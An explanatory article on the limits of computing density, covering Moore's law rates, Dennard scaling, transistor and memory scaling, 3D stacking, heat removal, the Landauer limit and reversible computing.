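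Other published rates are even faster, but they do not describe individual chips. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and the computation used to train leading language models doubles every 5.2 months. Companies achieve most of this growth by buying more chips and running them for longer, which does not increase computing power per litre.

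### Did one rate ever fit?

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that Moore's law had not slowed or ended, because it "never was valid". In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he found that the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

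Tuomi also tested the popular versions of the law. Starting from the 4004's 2,250 transistors in 1971, doubling every 18 months predicts about 1.5 billion transistors in 2000, but Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years comes much closer, at about 52 million, but it predicts about two and a half times the actual number for the Pentium II of 1997.

Even a correct count can mislead if the type of chip changes. In 1998 Intel sold a version of its Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a few months later one with 19 million. The added transistors were cache memory. On a graph of microprocessors this looks like 1.3 doublings in a few months, although Intel had only moved memory from elsewhere in the computer onto the processor. Tuomi thought such moves caused much of the rapid growth around 2000.

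Moore's own data had a similar weakness. In 1975, he used a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits to confirm his forecast of 65,000 components. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted the chip at about 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000. Tuomi compares it with Intel's 8080, a general-purpose processor with about 4,500 transistors.

Estimates of growth also depend on which date is used for each chip. Intel introduced a 16-kilobit DRAM chip in 1975 or 1976, but sales of such chips peaked around 1983. Most graphs use the year of introduction, but Moore's original law concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, which may justify using the later date. The two dates are about seven years apart, enough time for 3.5 doublings at two years each. Few graphs come with an explanation of which date was used.

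Tuomi's evidence refutes the claim that transistor counts doubled regularly every 18 months, but it does not show that a long-run average is useless. A forecaster in 1997 who started from the Pentium II's 7.5 million transistors and extended the 54-month doubling time would have predicted 22 million for 2004. The Pentium 4 of that year had 112 million. A two-year doubling time would have given 85 million, which is much closer, even though growth in the years before the forecast had been far slower.

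Ray Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that the rate depends on what one measures. Transistor counts leave out that each transistor also became faster and cheaper, so computing power per dollar can double sooner than the number of transistors does. Later data support this. NVIDIA's AI processors doubled in density only once between 2022 and 2026, while performance per dollar for AI chips was doubling every 1.7 years. But the same point is also a reason not to use the 18-month figure for computing per litre, which depends partly on transistor density. Density is now growing at well under half the rate that figure assumes.

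## Why did smaller transistors stop bringing the old gains?

Until about 2005, smaller transistors switched faster and used less energy. One generation of shrinking could multiply computing power per area by about 2.8 without producing more heat. Then the supply voltage stopped falling, heat kept clock speeds from rising, and shrinking only increased density. Density growth has slowed too, because some parts of a transistor are now only a few atoms thick, and the wires, contacts and memory cells around it hardly shrink any more.

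### Dennard scaling

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every length in a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by the same factor. That factor is about 0.7 (1/√2) per generation.

1. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 of its former area, or half, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The gate stores charge in proportion to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. Its capacitance (charge per volt) therefore falls to 0.5/0.7, or 0.7.
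3. With 0.7 of the capacitance and 0.7 of the voltage, the gate needs half the charge. The current that delivers it falls only to 0.7, so switching takes 0.7 of the time and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, which falls to 0.7³, or 0.35.
5. Power per area is the product of transistors per area, switches per second and energy per switch. That is 2 × 1.4 × 0.35, or 1, so the chip gets no hotter.

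Performance per area rises by a factor of 2 × 1.4, or 2.8, per generation, which is 1.5 doublings. If a generation takes two years, performance per area doubles every 16 months. This is close to House's 18 months, but his figure was for whole chips, which were also getting larger. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) reports that generations took about three years in the 1970s and 1980s, so performance per area would have doubled every 24 months. Dennard's rule therefore supports a doubling time below 18 months for a fixed area of silicon only for the decade or so when generations took two years and the voltage was still falling.

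### Why the voltage stopped falling

Manufacturers did not follow the rule closely at first. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that processors ran at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Chips could stay cool enough at that voltage because the industry had switched to CMOS circuits, which draw current mainly while switching and used about a tenth as much power as their predecessors. From the 500-nanometre generation on, voltage fell in step with size, to roughly 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. By Dennard's arithmetic, the smaller size and lower voltage together cut the energy per switch about 57-fold, with the lower voltage accounting for a factor of 15.

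The fall ended there because of the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. Below the threshold, some electrons still have enough thermal energy to cross from source to drain. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and does not change when the transistor shrinks. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage 100-fold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. If a transistor has a threshold of 320 millivolts, one generation of Dennard scaling lowers it to 224 millivolts, and leakage grows 16-fold. After a second generation, leakage is more than a hundred times the original.

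With the threshold fixed, the supply voltage can't fall much either, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at a threshold where leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching. Raising the threshold by half would nearly eliminate the leakage, but the supply would have to rise by about 40 percent to keep the same speed, and each operation would use twice the energy. In 2014 Markov gave the range of supply voltages as 0.5 to 2 volts, with a lower limit of around 0.2 volts.

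With a fixed voltage, the factors for one generation change:

| Factor per generation | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, rising clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Performance per area | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Doubling time of performance per area, with two-year generations | 16 months | 16 months | 24 months |

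If clock speeds keep rising, power density (power per area) doubles every generation. Manufacturers could tolerate little further increase, because power density had already risen 30-fold. Designers had been doubling clock speeds each generation instead of raising them 1.4-fold, partly by splitting work into shorter steps so that fewer gates had to switch in sequence during each clock cycle. Markov recounts that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling.

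Personal computers' clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. If clock speeds had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years after 2005, they would now be about 130 gigahertz, whereas Rubin runs at about 2.3 gigahertz.

Without the 1.4-fold gain from faster clocks, performance per area grows only as fast as density. Even at a fixed clock speed, power per area rises 1.4-fold each generation. If cooling does not improve, only 70 percent of the transistors that would otherwise be switching can do so, and performance per area grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, each generation, doubling every four years. Engineers call the part of a chip that must stay idle "dark silicon." Markov expected it to cover 99 percent of the chip soon, but if the active share falls by 30 percent each generation, that would take 13 generations.

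### Parts a few atoms thick

Transistors could shrink for so long because a digital part only has to distinguish yes from no. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares this to a pile of sand on a table. We can keep halving the pile and still see whether it is there, until only one grain is left.

Neighbouring atoms in silicon are 0.235 nanometres apart. Measured in that unit, most parts of a chip are still far from a single grain:

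| Part | Size in nanometres | Size in atomic spacings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from one gate to the next, Intel 18A | 50 | 210 |
| Distance from one wire to the next in the lowest layer, Intel 18A | 32 | 140 |
| Shortest practical gate in a flat transistor | 30 | 130 |
| Gate of an Intel research transistor | 6 | 26 |
| Thickness of the channel in current transistors | 5 | 21 |
| Gate insulator, 22-nanometre generation | 0.5 | 2 |

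The insulator between the gate and the channel (the strip of silicon that carries the current) reached the atomic scale first. Electrons tunnel through a layer only a few atoms thick, and a few missing atoms can change how the transistor behaves. Other materials let the gate control the channel through a thicker layer, but manufacturers have already switched to them.

Gates can't become much shorter without leaking either. When the source and drain are close together, the gate loses control over the current between them. A 2024 analysis on SemiWiki puts the practical minimum for a flat transistor at about 30 nanometres. Even a much shorter gate saves little space, because the distance from one gate to the next (the gate pitch) has several parts:

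gate pitch = gate length + width of the contact + 2 × thickness of the spacer

Intel's researchers have built transistors with 6-nanometre gates, but at a pitch of 45 nanometres, according to Semiconductor Digest. The contact and the insulating spacers take up the other 39 nanometres. Narrower contacts have more resistance and thinner spacers add unwanted capacitance, and both slow the transistor. The channel can't get much thinner either, because electrons flow less well through very thin silicon.

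An industry roadmap had predicted this. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that the roadmap engineers expected to run out of room for the contacts by about 2024. The forecast was nearly right about the gate pitch, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists as 50 nanometres for all three of Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A. It was wrong about density, which manufacturers have continued to raise in other ways.

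Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by adding small numbers of foreign atoms, called dopants. The atoms land at random, so a region that should contain N of them typically has about √N too many or too few. This variation matters more in smaller regions. At an illustrative 5 × 10^18 dopants per cubic centimetre, a cube 100 nanometres wide contains 5,000, give or take 1.4 percent, while a cube 20 nanometres wide contains 40, give or take 16 percent. As a result, small transistors built to the same design switch on at different voltages.

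Leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, so these differences do not cancel out. If one transistor's threshold is 80 millivolts too low and another's is 80 too high, the first leaks ten times the normal amount and the second a tenth, so their average leakage is about five times normal. Variation also makes manufacturers promise less. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to sell 80 percent of its chips. It has to advertise a speed that 90 percent of the chips exceed and a power that 90 percent stay below, although no chip is both that slow and that power-hungry. Adjusting each chip's supply voltage recovers some of the loss but can't correct differences between transistors on the same chip.

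Shrinking makes transistors faster, but not wires. If all of a wire's dimensions fall to 0.7 of their previous size, its resistance rises 1.4-fold because its cross-section halves, while its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its previous value. The wire's delay is proportional to resistance times capacitance, so it stays the same. If the wire's length stays fixed while its other dimensions shrink, its resistance doubles and its capacitance stays about the same, so its delay doubles every generation.

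Designers use thick wires for long distances, and chips went from four similar layers of wiring in 2000 to 16 layers with pitches that differed by a factor of up to 32. Designers also add repeaters, which are gates that only refresh a signal. In 2014 Markov put repeaters at 50 to 80 percent of all gates in high-performance chips. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), part of the industry's roadmap, forecast that resistance would rise steeply in both copper and its alternatives, so using other metals does not solve the problem. Intel even widened the pitch of its lowest wires from 30 nanometres to 32 when it moved to 18A.

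**Patterning.** Chip makers print patterns with light, which a lens can't focus to a point. For a regular pattern of lines, the smallest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) that one exposure can print is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older lasers. Current EUV machines, with an aperture of 0.33, can print a pitch as small as about 20 nanometres, and newer "High-NA" machines, with an aperture of 0.55, can reach about 12.

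In practice, the smallest printable pitch is larger than the diffraction limit. One reason is that an EUV photon has 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre one, so the same dose of light contains one-fourteenth as many photons, and their random arrival roughens the edges of the pattern. Manufacturers can print finer lines by splitting a pattern over several exposures, but each exposure adds steps and has to line up with the others. The diffraction limit therefore did not set the 32-nanometre pitch of Intel's lowest wires. Intel (2026) reports that printing directly with EUV, together with wider pitches, cut the process steps at two of the lowest layers by up to 42 percent.

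### Memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

The SRAM used for caches normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Each half of the cell keeps the other in its current state, so a mismatch between the halves can lose the bit. A chip has hundreds of millions of these cells. Random variation therefore limits memory more severely than logic.

TSMC's memory cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre process, and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) found the same size in N3E, its main 3-nanometre process. TSMC's *Memory*, a list of the company's research papers, also gives 0.021 for N2, although Tom's Hardware had expected about 0.0175. The list gives N2 a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, compared with the 32 that the journalist Dave Lammers gives for the 5-nanometre process. Memory density has therefore risen by only 19 percent in about five years, and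 at that rate it would double every 20 years.

TSMC achieved the gain by shrinking the circuits around the cells. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the new transistors have a larger difference between their on and off currents, so twice as many cells can share a line and the memory needs less supporting circuitry. Cells of this size with nothing between them would hold about 45 megabits per square millimetre, so removing the rest of that circuitry could add at most another 19 percent.

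WikiChip Fuse considered a hypothetical chip with ten billion transistors, 40 percent of them in memory. It estimated that moving the chip from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one would shrink it from 56 square millimetres to 44. The memory would take up 12.6 square millimetres on both, so its share of the area would rise from 22 to nearly 30 percent. If the logic then shrank to nothing and the memory stayed the same size, the chip would become only 3.5 times as dense as the 3-nanometre version, which is less than two doublings. These areas imply that logic became 1.4 times as dense between the two processes, less than the 1.6- to 1.7-fold gain that the article quotes. Real chips have a similar mix. In ten products that SemiWiki's analyst examined, memory took up slightly less than a third of the area and logic just under half.

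### What new transistor shapes regained

A gate that surrounds more of the channel can turn the current off more completely. A flat transistor has a gate on only one side of the channel. In 2011 Intel introduced the FinFET, in which the channel stands up as a thin fin and the gate covers three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel consists of stacked horizontal sheets, and the gate encloses each one. Both designs also keep the channel about 5 nanometres thick, which leaves little silicon beyond the gate's control.

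Better control reduces leakage, so designers can lower the threshold and supply voltages a little further. Intel reports that processor cores with gate-all-around transistors ran about 30 percent faster at roughly 0.5 volts than cores with fin-shaped transistors. Part of this gain comes from delivering power from the back of the chip. Power and signal wires normally share the layers above the transistors. Intel's 18A process moves the power wires below the transistors, where they can be thicker and leave more room for signal wires.

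| Step | Main change | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N16 to N7 | smaller fins | up to +30% | −55% | 3 times (logic) |
| TSMC N3E to N2P | gate-all-around | +18% | −36% | 1.2 times (logic) |
| Intel 3 to 18A | gate-all-around and backside power | +18% | −38% | 1.3 times (chip) |
| TSMC N2P to A16 | backside power | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | up to 1.10 times (chip) |
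| TSMC N2 to A14 | improved gate-all-around | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2 times (logic) |

Customers can have the full speed gain or the full power reduction, but not both. TSMC's figures for A16 and A14 are targets. As of November 2026, Intel was shipping chips with backside power, but TSMC had not yet earned revenue from A16, according to Sean (2026) in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*.

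The step to N2P improves speed and power about as much as Dennard's rule would for the same increase in density. When voltage and clock speed rise together, power grows roughly as the cube of the speed. By that approximation, a 1.2-fold increase in density should bring 16 percent more speed or 37 percent less power, close to TSMC's figures. For the threefold increase in density from N16 to N7, the same calculation gives 2.5 times the speed, but TSMC got a 30 percent increase. Gate-all-around transistors have thus recovered much of the gains lost to the fixed voltage, but a 1.2-fold increase in density is only about a quarter of a doubling.

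Intel's step combines both changes. Performance per area rises about 1.5-fold (1.3 × 1.18), compared with 2.8-fold for a full Dennard generation, and power per area rises 1.3-fold. Intel (2025) credits backside power with raising density by 5 to 10 percent and speed by up to 4 percent. Its 2026 figures are slightly higher. Blocks of circuitry are 6 to 11 percent smaller, and peak clock speeds are 5 to 6 percent higher because the voltage sags only a tenth as much when many transistors switch at once. Backside power can make chips harder to cool, since manufacturers grind away most of the silicon that used to spread the heat.

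The density gain in Intel's 18A came from shorter standard cells, not from a smaller gate pitch or finer wires. Standard cells are ready-made blocks, all of the same height, that designers use to build logic. Intel reduced that height from 210 nanometres to 160 in its densest library, a factor of 1.31, which accounts for the whole gain.

The research institute imec expects this pattern to continue. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that imec projects the gate pitch will fall from about 48 nanometres today to 42 around 2030, stay there until at least 2035, and reach 39 in 2038. Cell height would fall from 132 nanometres to 50. Based on height times pitch, density would rise 3.2-fold, or 1.7 doublings in 12 years, and the smaller pitch would contribute only 0.3 of those doublings. From about 2033 the roadmap also relies on stacking one transistor on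 top of another.

SemiWiki's analyst puts the practical limit at about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, assuming such stacks and channels less than a nanometre thick. Chips in 2024 had under 300 million per square millimetre, so about 2.3 doublings remained. Kumar's limit for the smallest transistor would allow 11 doublings from Rubin.

### Why more cores do not replace faster ones

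When clock speeds levelled off, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two slow cores can do the work of one fast core with less power, if the work divides neatly between them, because speeding up a circuit takes more energy at higher voltages. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, for a simple circuit, a small increase in speed takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Enlarging a single core brings a smaller gain. By a rule of thumb from Intel, a core's performance grows with the square root of its size, so doubling its transistors makes it only about 1.4 times as fast.

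But work often does not divide neatly. Suppose a fraction p of a program has to run in sequence and the rest can be spread over n cores. The program then speeds up by

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a tenth of the program is sequential, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast and 32 cores make it 7.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Doubling the clock speed would halve the time for both the sequential and parallel parts, if the memory could supply data fast enough.

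The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more cores often take on larger problems. Suppose a program is one-tenth sequential on a single core. If its parallel part grows with the number of cores while its sequential part stays the same, 1,000 cores can do about 900 times as much work in the same time. Processors like Rubin rely on this kind of work. Rubin has nearly 29,000 arithmetic units if its blocks are like those of earlier generations, and multiplying large matrices can keep them all busy because most of the individual multiplications are independent.

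Running work in parallel also adds overhead that a faster clock would avoid. The cores have to receive data and combine their results over wires that do not speed up as they shrink, and Markov noted in 2014 that chips already used more energy for communication than for computation. Computing density includes the operations of every core, even those a given program cannot use. If computing density doubles because a litre holds twice as many cores, a calculation in which each step needs the previous result runs no faster.

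## Can stacking circuits in three dimensions keep density per volume growing?

Stacking could put 100 to 10,000 times as many transistors into each litre without shrinking them, but they could not all run at full speed, because a stack produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surfaces. Unless cooling improves, computing per litre can therefore grow only as fast as the energy per operation falls. Ordinary circuits have roughly eight doublings of energy efficiency left. Going much further would require reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing bits and by running slowly.

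### How much room is there?

Rubin's silicon is 0.775 millimetres thick, and its transistors occupy about the top micrometre. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes an experimental memory stack with only about 3 micrometres of silicon in each layer. If wiring doubled each layer's thickness to 6 micrometres, 129 layers of circuits would fit into the thickness of one ordinary chip, giving seven doublings of transistors per litre.

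For an upper estimate, suppose the layers were as close together as the transistors within a layer. Rubin has 196 million transistors per square millimetre, so they are on average 71 nanometres apart. At that spacing, nearly 11,000 layers would fit, which would double the density 13 times. A real design would fit fewer because the wires between layers need space. At two years per doubling, stacking could replace 14 to 27 years of shrinking.

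### What have manufacturers stacked so far?

| What is stacked | Height of the stack | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash memory cells | about 280 to 320 layers | on sale |
| DRAM chips beside AI processors | typically 8 to 16 chips | on sale |
| Processor and memory chips bonded face to face | usually 2 chips | on sale, with finer connections in development |
| Logic transistors | 2 transistors | laboratory circuits |

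Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, has by far the most layers. Manufacturers deposit alternating sheets of conductor and insulator, etch narrow holes through them, and line the holes with a film that traps charge. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting sheet, so one etching step creates cells on many layers at once. SK Hynix has reached 321 layers, Samsung 286 and Micron 276, and Samsung's next generation will have more than 430, according to *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026). SK Hynix can etch through only about 120 layers at a time, so it builds three such blocks on top of one another. Kioxia and Sandisk have bonded two finished arrays of 218 layers each, and hope to exceed 1,000 layers with this method.

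Layer counts are almost as poor a guide to density as node names. Micron's 276-layer chip and SK Hynix's 321-layer chip both hold roughly 21 gigabits per square millimetre. A 332-layer design from Kioxia and Sandisk will hold 29 gigabits. At three bits per cell, that is nearly ten billion transistors per square millimetre, about 50 times Rubin's density. But these transistors form a regular grid that only stores data, and a read uses few of them at a time, so they produce little heat.

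AI processors such as Rubin sit beside stacks of DRAM chips called high-bandwidth memory. In conventional stacks, tiny solder bumps join the chips. The experimental stack with 3 micrometres of silicon per layer instead has eight layers of DRAM fused directly onto a layer of logic. Samsung has built 16 tiers of DRAM cells on one wafer, which is closer to how manufacturers make flash.

When manufacturers bond two chips face to face, the benefit depends on how many connections fit between them. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) puts the spacing at about 50 micrometres for ordinary solder bumps and 1 to 9 micrometres for direct copper-to-copper bonds. A spacing of 9 micrometres gives about 12,000 connections per square millimetre, or one for every 16,000 transistors at Rubin's density. A spacing of 1 micrometre would give one for every 200 transistors.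 Designers can therefore split a processor between two chips, but they can't yet connect each transistor to the one above it.

To do that, they have to stack the transistors themselves. Logic circuits use n-type and p-type transistors, which normally sit side by side. Placing one on top of the other nearly halves the area of the pair. In December 2025 TSMC presented the first ring of 101 inverters made this way, along with the smallest six-transistor memory cell so far, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025). An inverter turns a one into a zero and vice versa, so the signal in a ring with an odd number of them keeps switching, which makes the ring a good test of speed. At the 2026 symposium, Samsung presented stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, and Intel presented inverters with a pitch of 45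 nanometres.

IBM's version, the nanostack, fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area as the company's 2-nanometre design, according to *What is a nanostack?*. IBM (2026) has demonstrated a working inverter. The bonding layer between the two transistors is less than 30 nanometres thick, so the chip hardly gets thicker and density per litre also nearly doubles. More Than Moore expects the first products with stacked transistors in about 2031, two years before imec's roadmap relies on them.

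A stack of two adds at most one doubling, and taller stacks are hard to build because making the upper transistors requires heat that can damage the lower ones. With conventional methods, the threshold voltage of IBM's transistors rose from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and their leakage grew about a hundredfold. IBM avoided this damage by changing how it makes the gates. Flash makers can add layers more easily because they etch the same pattern through many layers at once, whereas each layer of logic needs its own pattern.

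### Heat has to leave through the surface

A one-litre cube of circuits has sides 10 centimetres long and a surface area of 600 square centimetres. If cooling removes 100 watts from each square centimetre, the cube can shed 60 kilowatts.

NVIDIA's H100 draws 700 watts and has 814 square millimetres of silicon (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Epoch AI, 2023). That is 86 watts per square centimetre, slightly less than the cooling assumed for the cube can remove. If the H100's silicon is as thick as a standard wafer, a litre would hold about 130 slices of it, each 10 centimetres square. Each slice would produce 8.6 kilowatts of heat, for a total of 1.1 megawatts, more than 18 times what the cube can shed. Only seven slices could run at full power, even if thinning them to 6 micrometres raised their number to almost 17,000. For Rubin the total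 would be 1.9 megawatts per litre, including its share of the data centre's power.

Even 60 kilowatts is optimistic for a solid cube, because heat from the middle has to travel through the silicon to reach the surface. If a block of pure silicon produced that much heat evenly, its centre would be more than 200 degrees Celsius hotter than its surface.

Smaller cubes do better. For a cube with sides of length a that sheds q watts per unit of surface,

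power per volume = 6q/a

A cubic millimetre could shed 6 watts, 100 times as much per unit of volume as the litre cube, because it has more surface for its volume. Engineers can therefore cool a large block better by cutting it into slices with coolant in between. If the slices and gaps were equally thick, a litre would hold about 65 H100-like slices, all at full power, and shed 560 kilowatts. That is nine times the power of the uncut cube, or just over three extra doublings. If the water warmed by 30 degrees, the block would need more than four litres of it every second. Thinner slices and gaps would provide still more surface, but halving the height of the gaps quadruples the pressure needed to push water through them at the same speed.

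Heat already affects experimental stacks. Intel has tested a neural-network processor made of bonded chips, with temperature sensors less than 216 micrometres apart. By slowing down individual cores as they heated up, Intel cut the delay on a neural-network task by 24 percent. IBM says the nanostack needs improvements before companies can adopt it, including bonding materials that conduct heat better. IBM also projects that its transistors will use 70 percent less energy than its 2-nanometre design at the same speed. If so, fitting twice as many into the same area would still produce 40 percent less heat. If customers instead used the advertised 50 percent gain in speed at equal power, heat per area would double.

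### How far away is the Landauer limit?

With heat removal fixed, computing density depends only on energy:

operations per second per litre = watts removed per litre / joules per operation

Each doubling therefore requires the energy per operation to fall by half. The Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit at room temperature. How many halvings remain depends on what a switch costs today, and published figures vary widely:

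| What the figure describes | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest practical energy for a conventional transistor | 1 × 10^-17 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Rubin, per switch | 3.3 × 10^-17 | 11,000 | 13 to 14 |
| H100, per switch | 4.8 × 10^-17 | 17,000 | 14 |
| One logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million | 15 to 25 |

The figures for Rubin and the H100 assume that a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle. The range for a gate comes from Ho and colleagues. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper about software for designing low-energy circuits, puts switching energy at about a million times the Landauer limit, which would leave 20 doublings.

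A round figure of 10^-17 joules per switch, which gives 12 doublings, is therefore too low for today's chips. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) gives this figure as the floor for conventional transistors, which in practice need a supply of at least half a volt. By that estimate, Rubin is less than two doublings from the floor, and conventional transistors could not achieve the 12 doublings beyond it. The floor may be lower for slow circuits. Markov notes that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy.

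At the Landauer limit, the 60-kilowatt cube could erase 2.1 × 10^25 bits per second. Bremermann's limit for a litre of silicon is 84 doublings higher. Adding Rubin's 13 or 14 doublings gives more than the 92 between Rubin and Bremermann's limit, because the cube can't run all its silicon at full power. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would have to shed 4 × 10^26 watts from its one-litre volume.

### Why ordinary circuits will stop sooner

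A circuit that stored each bit with only the Landauer energy would be useless. The chance that thermal motion flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between zero and one. For a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. Rubin makes about 2.4 × 10^27 switches in a year, so to expect only one thermal error a year it would need a barrier of 63 kT, or about 90 times the Landauer limit. Reliability alone thus removes six or seven of Rubin's 13 or 14 doublings, although error correction could recover some of them. Ho and colleagues likewise allow ten to a hundred times the limit. (They put kT ln 2 at 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is really the value of kT, but the difference is only half a doubling.)

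Reaching the Landauer limit also requires erasing bits arbitrarily slowly, because faster erasure releases more heat. Conventional chips store a bit as charge on a capacitor and discard that charge when the bit changes. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes most of the gap between today's circuits and the limit to this discharge.

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become if designers optimised them for nothing else. They added two costs for each four-bit operation:

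energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × capacitance per wire × voltage²)

They assumed that an operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches and about as many short wires, at between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They drew random values from these ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. They converted this to 16-bit operations and found that it was 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, or roughly five to ten doublings. Rubin has achieved little of this improvement. On 16-bit numbers, and counting its share of the data centre's power, the limit is still about 180 times Rubin's efficiency.

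Davidson and colleagues' figure of 21 to 22 doublings is far higher than any of these estimates for conventional chips. It counts only the bits an operation must discard, so it assumes that designers could eliminate nearly all the other switching in today's chips.

Stacking can save energy by shortening wires. In Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from separate DRAM takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15. Fetching one 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations. If the memory is directly above the processor, the data travel micrometres instead of centimetres. For work that moves a lot of data, the energy saved may matter more than the extra transistors per litre.

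### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. Ordinary addition loses information because an answer of 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. A computer could avoid the loss by recording every step, but Rolf Landauer dismissed this idea because the records would soon fill the computer's memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution, which Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the result, then runs everything backward, which clears the records without losing information. The calculation takes twice as long this way.

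This saves little energy unless the circuits also stop discarding charge. When a fixed voltage V charges a capacitance C, the circuit loses

E = ½CV²

however slowly it runs. Adiabatic circuits instead raise the voltage gradually, over a time T. If R is the resistance of the path and T is much longer than RC, the loss is only

E = (RC/T) × CV²

When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the power supply. A ramp lasting 100 times RC cuts the loss to a fiftieth of the conventional amount.

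Thornton explains why such a circuit also needs reversible logic. Charge can return to the supply only along a path that depends on the stored bit. If the circuit has erased the information that determines the path, it has to dump the charge and loses energy of the order of CV², thousands of times the Landauer limit or more. Reversible logic therefore saves energy even when circuits still dissipate far more than that limit.

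The main drawback is lower speed, since halving the energy per operation requires a ramp twice as long. Hannah Earley, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calculated this relationship precisely in 2022. Quanta Magazine calls AI the most promising application, because many processors can share the work and each can run slowly. Stacking could supply those processors. Suppose a litre holds four times as many layers and each runs at half speed. The litre then does twice as many operations, each using half the energy, so it produces no more heat. Two doublings of layers therefore give one doubling of computing, and the 7 to 13 doublings of room estimated above would give about three to six doublings of computing.

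Each layer would then be around ten to a hundred times slower, and a calculation that can't run in parallel would take that much longer. Slowing down also stops helping at some point, because transistors leak and slower operations leak more. Most adiabatic designs need about twice as many transistors, because each signal travels with its opposite, and they need a power supply that can produce the ramps and recover their energy efficiently. Thornton expects them to suit repetitive calculations rather than general-purpose processors.

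Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in conventional chips, since wires and repeaters use 30 to 60 percent of the total. If they kept using the same amount, even logic that used no energy would make a chip only 1.7 to 3.3 times as efficient. Adiabatic circuits can reduce this loss by ramping the voltage on the wires too. In a presentation, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) concluded that silicon could still become orders of magnitude more efficient than conventional logic allows, but only if designers apply both adiabatic switching and reversible logic aggressively.

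Prototypes have shown much smaller savings. Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded, has built a chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, or about half a doubling in energy efficiency, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In May 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) had reported a company figure of 50 percent from initial tests. Neither percentage means much without the speed at which Vaire measured it, since any adiabatic circuit saves more energy when it runs more slowly.

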